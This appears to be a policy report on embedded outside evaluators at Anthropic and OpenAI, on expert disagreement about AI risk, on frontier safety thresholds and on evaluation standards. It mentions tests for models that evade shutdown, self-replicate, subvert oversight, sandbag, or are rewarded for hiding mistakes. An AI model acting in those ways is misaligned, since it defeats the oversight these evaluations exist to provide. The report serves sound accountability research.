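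The main weakness of the design is that the evaluator tests only the claims the developer was willing to make. A company could state narrow claims, pass every test and leave its worst problem unexamined. Apollo Research has also argued for a broader review, called a training-run assessment, which would cover how the developer responded to warning signs during training.

### What the companies agreed to

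The table compares six engagements. The first took place before the September pledges, and the last four are the agreements of November 16.

| Engagement | Scope and length | Access to staff | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal monitoring system; July 21 to August 11 | Some technical staff | A broad summary |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards; investment planned over five years | Direct conversations with employees | Reports, under rules still unsettled in September |
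| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion; four months | Employees approved by OpenAI | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a monitoring test may follow | None mentioned in OpenAI's description | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | Findings, but none about internal-only models |
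| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to the summer pilot. Reuters reports that OpenAI gave them access to internal code and documentation, accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. The researchers wrote a detailed 61-page report for OpenAI to act on and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which outsiders have little means of checking.

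Anthropic announced on September 18 that it had engaged Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe models during training and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. As announced, this is both the broadest and the vaguest of the six engagements. Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out and that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

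OpenAI's agreements are more specific and much narrower. METR will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did in training, and the misalignment that OpenAI's monitors recorded. METR sets its own priorities within the run, so it can look for problems that no stated claim covers. But OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

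Transluce, another outside evaluator, will check how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute their answers. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. thezvi welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer without much helping outsiders judge whether OpenAI's claims are true.

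The four organisations mostly examine different things, so readers will seldom be able to compare two evaluators' answers to the same question. METR and Apollo could be an exception, because both will look for misbehaviour connected with training. If OpenAI shows Apollo the run that METR studies, the two reports could confirm or contradict each other.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least once a quarter. OpenAI's shorter engagements can catch problems, but they can't show whether a fix still works after the evaluators have left. A fixed schedule can also end before the evaluators have all the evidence. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit.

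### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If that business is significant, the arrangement fails the Forum's condition on independence, because Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract by publishing bad news. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice as an advantage. The evaluation partnership is non-exclusive, and Anthropic said it would add other evaluators, according to ANI's *Anthropic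 partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. More evaluators would reduce the damage if one were biased, provided they examined the same questions.

METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, and in September it was discussing self-funded work at Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. Personal ties are harder to measure than a fee, and they will be common in a small field where people often know each other.

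Neither ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* nor the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio mentions who pays for the OpenAI engagements. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the firms it hosts, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it might also want to stay on good terms with such a wealthy potential buyer.

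Apollo Research recuses anyone considered to have a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. That rule deals with individual conflicts of interest, but it can't remove Apollo's own interest in being invited back.

### When the company withholds evidence

An evaluator may see evidence that it can't publish. AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, since an evaluator could take it to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and stopping embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. If such a ban covered whole organisations, METR couldn't assess Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, which would make the two companies harder to compare. Having a colleague watch could also discourage employees from speaking frankly to evaluators.

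Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Both companies dispute at least part of this account. OpenAI says it only redacts confidential information and doesn't want the right to approve whole reports. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. Accenture, the evaluator with the closest known business ties to Anthropic, is presumably one of the new firms, and would therefore have less control over its report than the evaluators Anthropic has worked with before.

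The rules on redaction at OpenAI have improved since the summer. In the pilot, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers can't tell whether anything is missing. Under Apollo's newer terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

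OpenAI can also refuse to show Apollo something if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Here too, it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders can't easily check that promise. For example, the rewards used in training may be a trade secret, but Apollo needs them to find out whether training encouraged subversion. Charnock and colleagues want developers to give evaluators a specific reason for every refusal. By collecting these reasons, evaluators could at least notice if a company calls information confidential only when it is embarrassing.

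Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that one training task rewarded the model for hiding a mistake. Apollo can look for the task in the training data and publish what it finds. If it can't find the task, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the researcher's statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions.

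The rule has some merit because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an informal remark doesn't commit the company as a formal statement does. But a refusal is hard to interpret. OpenAI might decline because the statement is false, because it is confidential, or because it is true and embarrassing. If OpenAI often declines because of confidentiality, a careful reader will learn little from another refusal.

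The Forum wants disagreements between evaluators and employees to be published, but the attestation rule makes that difficult too. If an OpenAI researcher doubts one of the four claims and the records don't settle the matter, OpenAI would apparently have to attest that its own researcher disagrees with the company before Apollo could report the doubt.

A company can influence what evaluators write even without a formal right to approve it. In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood could say that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A legal duty to admit evaluators would reduce that pressure more than editorial independence on paper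 does.

### Criticism of OpenAI's agreements

Many safety researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes are very narrow. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

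The approved list is the most serious of these restrictions. METR interviewed an Anthropic employee in 2025 to check whether the company's own answers were honest. Such a check is much less useful when the company chooses who answers. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming things evaluators learn informally. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask for, but it doesn't help them much with employees they have never heard of and who might not want the company to know about the conversation.

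thezvi raises a different objection, that none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had presented this as a main purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's four claims are mostly about models, and a company could pass all the tests while breaking its own rules on, say, who has to approve a release.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn made critics more suspicious. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed the two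 men's account and said it remained committed to embedding evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements why OpenAI dismissed the three. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make embedded evaluations less informative. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and evaluators learn little from an interview if the employee fears a frank answer could end their career. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, which Korbak called an "awkward overpromise".

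OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says that evaluators are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The access, though limited, does let Apollo and METR study training records that almost no outsider has seen, and thezvi, like several other critics, would be satisfied with the agreements as a first step. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. OpenAI and METR are still discussing a monitoring assessment, which OpenAI says it intends to be broader than an earlier exercise. The assessment's final scope will be one sign of whether access is growing.

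Better access would not solve the problem named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator may spend months inside a company without producing anything that helps an outsider decide whether a claim is true. In the METR and Redwood pilot, for example, researchers had deep access, but the public can't use most of what they wrote. A narrow finding with its method and data may be more useful to a reader than a general assurance from someone who has seen everything.

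Publication alone won't resolve a disagreement between an evaluator and its host. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a senior employee be formally accountable for the response and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A government body would step in if that failed. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Readers could then see what was still in dispute.

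When the companies announced the November agreements, no evaluator had yet reported an unwelcome finding under them. Apollo gave no start date for its pilot, and OpenAI's reports from this phase were still to come. The findings from embedded work so far come from the earlier pilots and the Hugging Face investigation, and they mostly concern weaknesses that the companies had good reason to fix. They show that embedded evaluators can find things the staff missed, but they do not show how a company behaves when an evaluator rejects one of its public claims.

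Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have made weaker commitments. NPR reports that their executives signed the White House Accord's pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge's wording does not require the auditor or evaluator to work on site. Elon Musk has also voiced general support for embedding evaluators. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies was publicly known to have an embedded evaluator.

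## How experts turn the same results into different risk estimates

METR accepted Anthropic's claim about what Opus 4.6 could do but doubted that the claim was enough to call the risk low. Researchers have studied such disagreements by giving panels of experts and forecasters the same questions and recording how much their risk estimates differ.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years). Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most of them worked on AI safety or related research. Participants read background material, argued in an online forum and met in pairs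 on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these estimates:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop in the concerned group's estimates. Six people lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates either.

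The institute had picked these people because they disagreed. It chose sceptics who had earlier put the risk of extinction below 1%, and looked for concerned participants it expected to put the risk above 10%, starting with names suggested by its funder, Open Philanthropy. The two medians therefore don't represent AI experts and forecasters in general. In a larger tournament the year before, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That gap was narrower, but it also persisted. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially move either side.

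The 22 participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best one was whether the evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models can work out how to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through how the answer would affect a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

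| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake puts the chance of such a finding at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%. The researchers combine these estimates into 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, 1 point less than before. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

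If an evaluator announced that a model could copy itself and evade shutdown, Blake's and Yael's estimates would move nearly 8 points further apart. They would move closer only if years passed without such a finding, which would reassure Yael. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance of the finding. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities in a very weak form.

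The concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others would be relieved that evaluators were good enough to notice.

The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Whether the US government would require tests before deployment made no difference to the median person in either group. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions that no test of a current model addresses. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that period, and the median concerned participant gave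 40%.

### What a virology test implies about epidemics

Test results ought to matter more to estimates of a specific harm in the near future. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The increase of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

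Most participants thought no model would do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. An expert who stood by the conditional forecast would therefore have had to raise their risk estimate fivefold immediately. But OpenAI, using its own tests, put o3 below its "High" level in biology.

The experts' answers were also inconsistent. Their median estimate was 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. This was slightly lower than their estimate for a good test score, even though the scenario sounds more alarming. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that many experts didn't work through each step from a test score to laboratory skill to an epidemic.

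Safeguards made a larger difference. In the scenario where half of non-experts could synthesize influenza, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies took measures against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Two reviewers who agree about the model could therefore differ by a factor of about three if only one of them expects those safeguards.

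Risk estimates also depend on an assumption about how many people an epidemic would kill, which a test can't supply. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines a case in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza. If a study of the operational side also found a significant effect, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. This rise in probability is smaller than the one the institute's experts gave, but it implies many more deaths than the minimum of 1,200 because the paper assumes that a typical epidemic would kill around two million people. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the calculation gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

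### A forecast with an answer

Forecasts about epidemics are hard to check, but one step in the reasoning, whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, is easier to test. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some without biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

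| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual results amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it contradicts the 27% forecast.

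The two panels made errors in opposite directions. The first expected models to match virologists on the test years later than they did. The second expected models of that generation to help a beginner in the laboratory far more than they did. An expert who made both mistakes might still reach a sensible estimate of the risk, because the errors would partly cancel out.

The result had little effect on the forecasters' median estimate of epidemic risk for 2028, which went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median rose to 0.7%. These forecasters roughly doubled their risk estimate in response to a fivefold gain in demonstrated laboratory skill, whereas the experts in the earlier study had multiplied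 theirs by five in response to a test score.

Estimates in the second survey were also closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that information builds consensus. But the forecasters had seen each other's numbers as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

The virologists did worst in this trial even though they knew the most about laboratory work, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for beginners. But the differences between the groups are noisy and come from a single experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had an answer by mid-2025. There is not yet a good reason to prefer either group's long-term estimates.

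### From hacking exercises to economic damage

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to make each step from score to risk explicit. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one part of an imagined attack, in which a cybercrime group has used targeted fake emails to get into a large American company and now needs working malware.

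The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in 330. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success using a model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. They first answered alone, then discussed each other's answers and revised their own. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts didn't have to agree. The researchers averaged the final answers.

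On average, the experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with models that could solve everything in Cybench. Murray and colleagues report a "large divergence in opinion". Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misread what was being asked.

The researchers had also told everyone that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The estimate of 30–35% may partly reflect that starting figure. The researchers could have measured this effect by giving half the experts a different starting figure, or none.

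Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, expanded this into a method with six steps.

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios. They used nine, such as ransomware and disruption of infrastructure.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each one launches per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
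3. Estimate these four factors without AI, from threat reports, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose test results that could indicate how much AI helps. They used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench.
5. Have experts estimate each factor for a model with a given score, along with a range of uncertainty.
6. Draw random values from those ranges many times and combine them into a distribution of annual damage.

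*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, uses experts as an intermediate step in estimating risk, as the nuclear industry does, although the team would prefer to calculate risk directly from a model's capabilities.

Nine cybersecurity experts carried out the fifth step for one scenario. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. A probability can't exceed 100%, but there is no comparable limit on how many criminals might take up hacking once a model makes it easy. The experts also disagreed more as the test tasks got harder.

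Suppose one expert expects 100 groups to launch two attacks each per year, with a 10% chance of success and $5 million in damage per success. Expected damage is then $100 million a year. Another expert expects 300 groups to launch five attacks each, with a 12% chance of success and $10 million in damage per success, which comes to $1.8 billion a year. The second estimate is 18 times the first, although the experts nearly agree on the chance of success, the factor closest to what a hacking test measures.

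Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but they hope the numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree. That aim seems realistic, because the two experts in the example could stop arguing about the benchmark and look for data on how many criminal groups there are.

Because experts are scarce, the team also used language models to simulate them. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain. Nobody can yet say which set of estimates is better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises a workshop, calls the lack of real outcomes to check estimates against a key unresolved challenge. The human baseline is also uncertain, because estimates differ between groups of human experts.

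### High, Critical and CB-1

Developers mostly describe levels of capability in words rather than estimating risk in numbers, and they promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one of those levels. The table paraphrases some of the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025).

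| Developer | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat without human involvement |
| OpenAI | High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
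| OpenAI | Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
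| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1, cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A model could reach OpenAI's High level in biology and remain below Anthropic's CB-1, although the two look like the closest match because both concern people with little training. This could happen if the model helped a novice grow a known pathogen but not spread it. OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a model could reach High even if it added little to what other AI models already offer.

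Google DeepMind's levels depend on expected harm, which makes them closer to risk claims than capability claims. To apply them, someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. SaferAI's experts differed most on these two quantities.

GPT-6 Astra shows why one company's risk labels can't be translated into another's. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI classified it as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber. That label doesn't show whether Astra would reach CB-1, which covers chemical and biological weapons, because a model can be much better at hacking than at biology. Astra would very likely exceed Google DeepMind's first cyber level, but an assessor would still have to support that conclusion with an argument about expected harm. The names don't show which level is more dangerous, even though "Critical" sounds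 worse than "CB-1". To compare two models, an assessor would have to apply one company's definition to both, using the same tests.

Even a single company's definition leaves room for argument over words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Some developers measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. The scores reflect SaferAI's view, based on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, that companies should state an acceptable probability and severity of harm. A developer might reply that an honest description in words is better than a number nobody can defend, and SaferAI's advice against relying on its exact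 numbers partly supports that reply. But if the description is vague enough, outsiders can't tell when the developer has broken its promise.

### Missing consensus and missing evidence

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts unresolved problems into three classes: those where experts lack a scientific or technical consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Experts may lack a consensus because nobody has the relevant data or because they draw different conclusions from the same data, and the survey has no separate class for missing evidence.

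Uncertainty about whether current models help novices in a laboratory comes mainly from missing evidence. Active Site ran a trial that answered this question for models from mid-2025, and repeating it with newer models could change the answer. It is harder to find out how many criminals would use AI for ransomware, but records of real attacks would help.

Blake and Yael, by contrast, had the same material and two months to discuss it. They disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments about unprecedented events, and a new test result would have changed little. Research on automating AI development has a similar problem. METR (2025) noted some progress in measuring models' ability to do such research, but significant disagreement about what the measurements imply.

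The choice of experts affects which risks get attention. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on a panel with many members from Chinese companies and universities. It treats crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, because these already cause harm. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe as insufficiently understood. The concerned group in the 2023 project might agree and still put the risk at 20%.

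A single percentage can hide how much of an estimate is guesswork. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank and three are hidden. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. One expert may guess that none of the hidden sides has a star and another that all three do, but both can accept the range. If they reported the range alongside their best guesses, a decision-maker could see that they agree about the evidence and differ only about the hidden sides.

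## Written standards for running and reporting evaluations

Experts may have good reasons to disagree about risk, but many disputes over test results arise because one party turned the filters off, allowed more tokens or used another grader without the other party knowing. Written standards are meant to prevent this by settling such choices before anyone runs a test. Governments, developers and evaluators have published a series of voluntary standards since the summer of 2025. These show what people have agreed to, but there is much less evidence about whether testers follow them.

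### Rules for running a test

The American government has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI asked for comments on the first draft by March 31, 2026. NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge and that it wants people to adopt them voluntarily.

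The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, built its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators on this draft. The network separates comparability in grading from comparability in prompts and settings. Under the guide, evaluators should always grade every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. But they may give each model different prompts and settings to find out what it can do at its best, because a poorly suited prompt shows little about a model's ability.

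Two institutes can therefore follow the guide and still publish different scores for the same model. If the American and British institutes had followed it in the network's first joint exercise, their reading scores would still have differed, but both would have had to write down why they chose their prompts.

The network also says evaluators should split their questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported score. It calls tuning on the reported questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a starting point, since an evaluator with thousands of questions doesn't need most of them for tuning.

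A third recommendation is that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a company that hosts a model may serve it in a degraded state. The network suggests doing this on the first set of questions, which may contain only five. That is too few to detect a loss of 10 points, since a model that can answer 80% of such questions will get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time. The check can still expose a server that returns empty answers.

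The network's advice on records would help most in a later dispute. Evaluators should keep full logs of the model's work and of the grader's decisions, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting. Two parties with these logs can regrade each other's runs without repeating them.

The guide doesn't cover safeguard tests, agents, propensity, assessments that need expert judgement, or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search. It also doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. The network says that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, and it lists further reading for several of the gaps. But the most serious disputes are about kinds of evidence outside the guide's scope, such as AISI's cyber ranges, Apollo's sandbagging tests and the laboratory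 trial with 153 novices.

### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook covers agents. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing and to choose a harness that suits that kind of claim.

| Claim | Appropriate harness |
|---|---|
| The model can do this kind of task | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have |
| One model is better than another | The same harness for both, or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
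| The safeguards withstand attack | Whatever produces the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question |

These rules resolve some disputes by showing that both parties are right about different claims. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the Standard harness supports a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and other models, while the Provider Adapter harness supports a claim about the best Astra can do. The rules' weak point is that OpenAI gives no way to decide which set-up is "credible". A developer and an evaluator who disagree about whether an attacker would spend $2,000 or $200,000 will also disagree about that.

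OpenAI also asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because many customers use the models through Codex, and other harnesses can badly understate what the models can do, as one did for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench. OpenAI calls Codex a floor, so evaluators can still try something stronger. They can also inspect the command-line version, which is open source, and keep using the same release. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted to look safe would prefer a weak harness, so the request doesn't seem self-serving there.

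The concern is that a developer is helping to design its own test. OpenAI can train its models to work well in Codex and can change Codex between evaluations. An evaluator with four days of access may have time for little more than the baseline, which is meant to be a minimum rather than the whole test.

The concern is more serious when evaluators compare companies. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents from different developers, but a rival's model may work less well with it. The request is reasonable for tests of OpenAI's own models if evaluators also use a harness they choose themselves. For comparisons, a fixed set of several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would be fairer, especially if it included each developer's own.

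### What a report should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives (one set applies to human graders and another to automatic ones), so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover six subjects:

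- how the test relates to a threat, with an example question
- how the developer built and graded it
- the model version, the safeguards and the elicitation
- the results and their uncertainty
- a comparison with human experts or another baseline
- the conclusions, including what result would have changed them and any notable disagreement about what the results mean

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

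Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three model reports from the spring of 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one report, but only eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. Each developer's best-documented test met fewer criteria, even counting those met in part: 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Opus 4, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

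Details missing from evaluation reports changed what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. But it had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

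None of the three reports gave an example question, the full elicitation procedure or the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most in a dispute, as METR found when OpenAI did not disclose its biology thresholds for gpt-oss. Developers sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Reed and colleagues suggest that they black out the dangerous parts of an example question and show the full elicitation details to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the developers followed good practice.

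This measurement covers reports written before the standard existed, so it doesn't show whether developers now follow it. The researchers chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, which makes the industry look better than it was. They had also helped write the standard, and they concede that others could score some items differently. The bigger limitation is that STREAM measures only disclosure, so a developer could get full marks for completely describing a poor test.

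Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) covers safety evaluations, which it defines as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its capabilities. Both the network and OpenAI had set this subject aside. Anthropic's definition includes tests of how a model responds to harmful requests, which other testers might call safeguard tests. Two reports that mention "propensity" may therefore be about different things.

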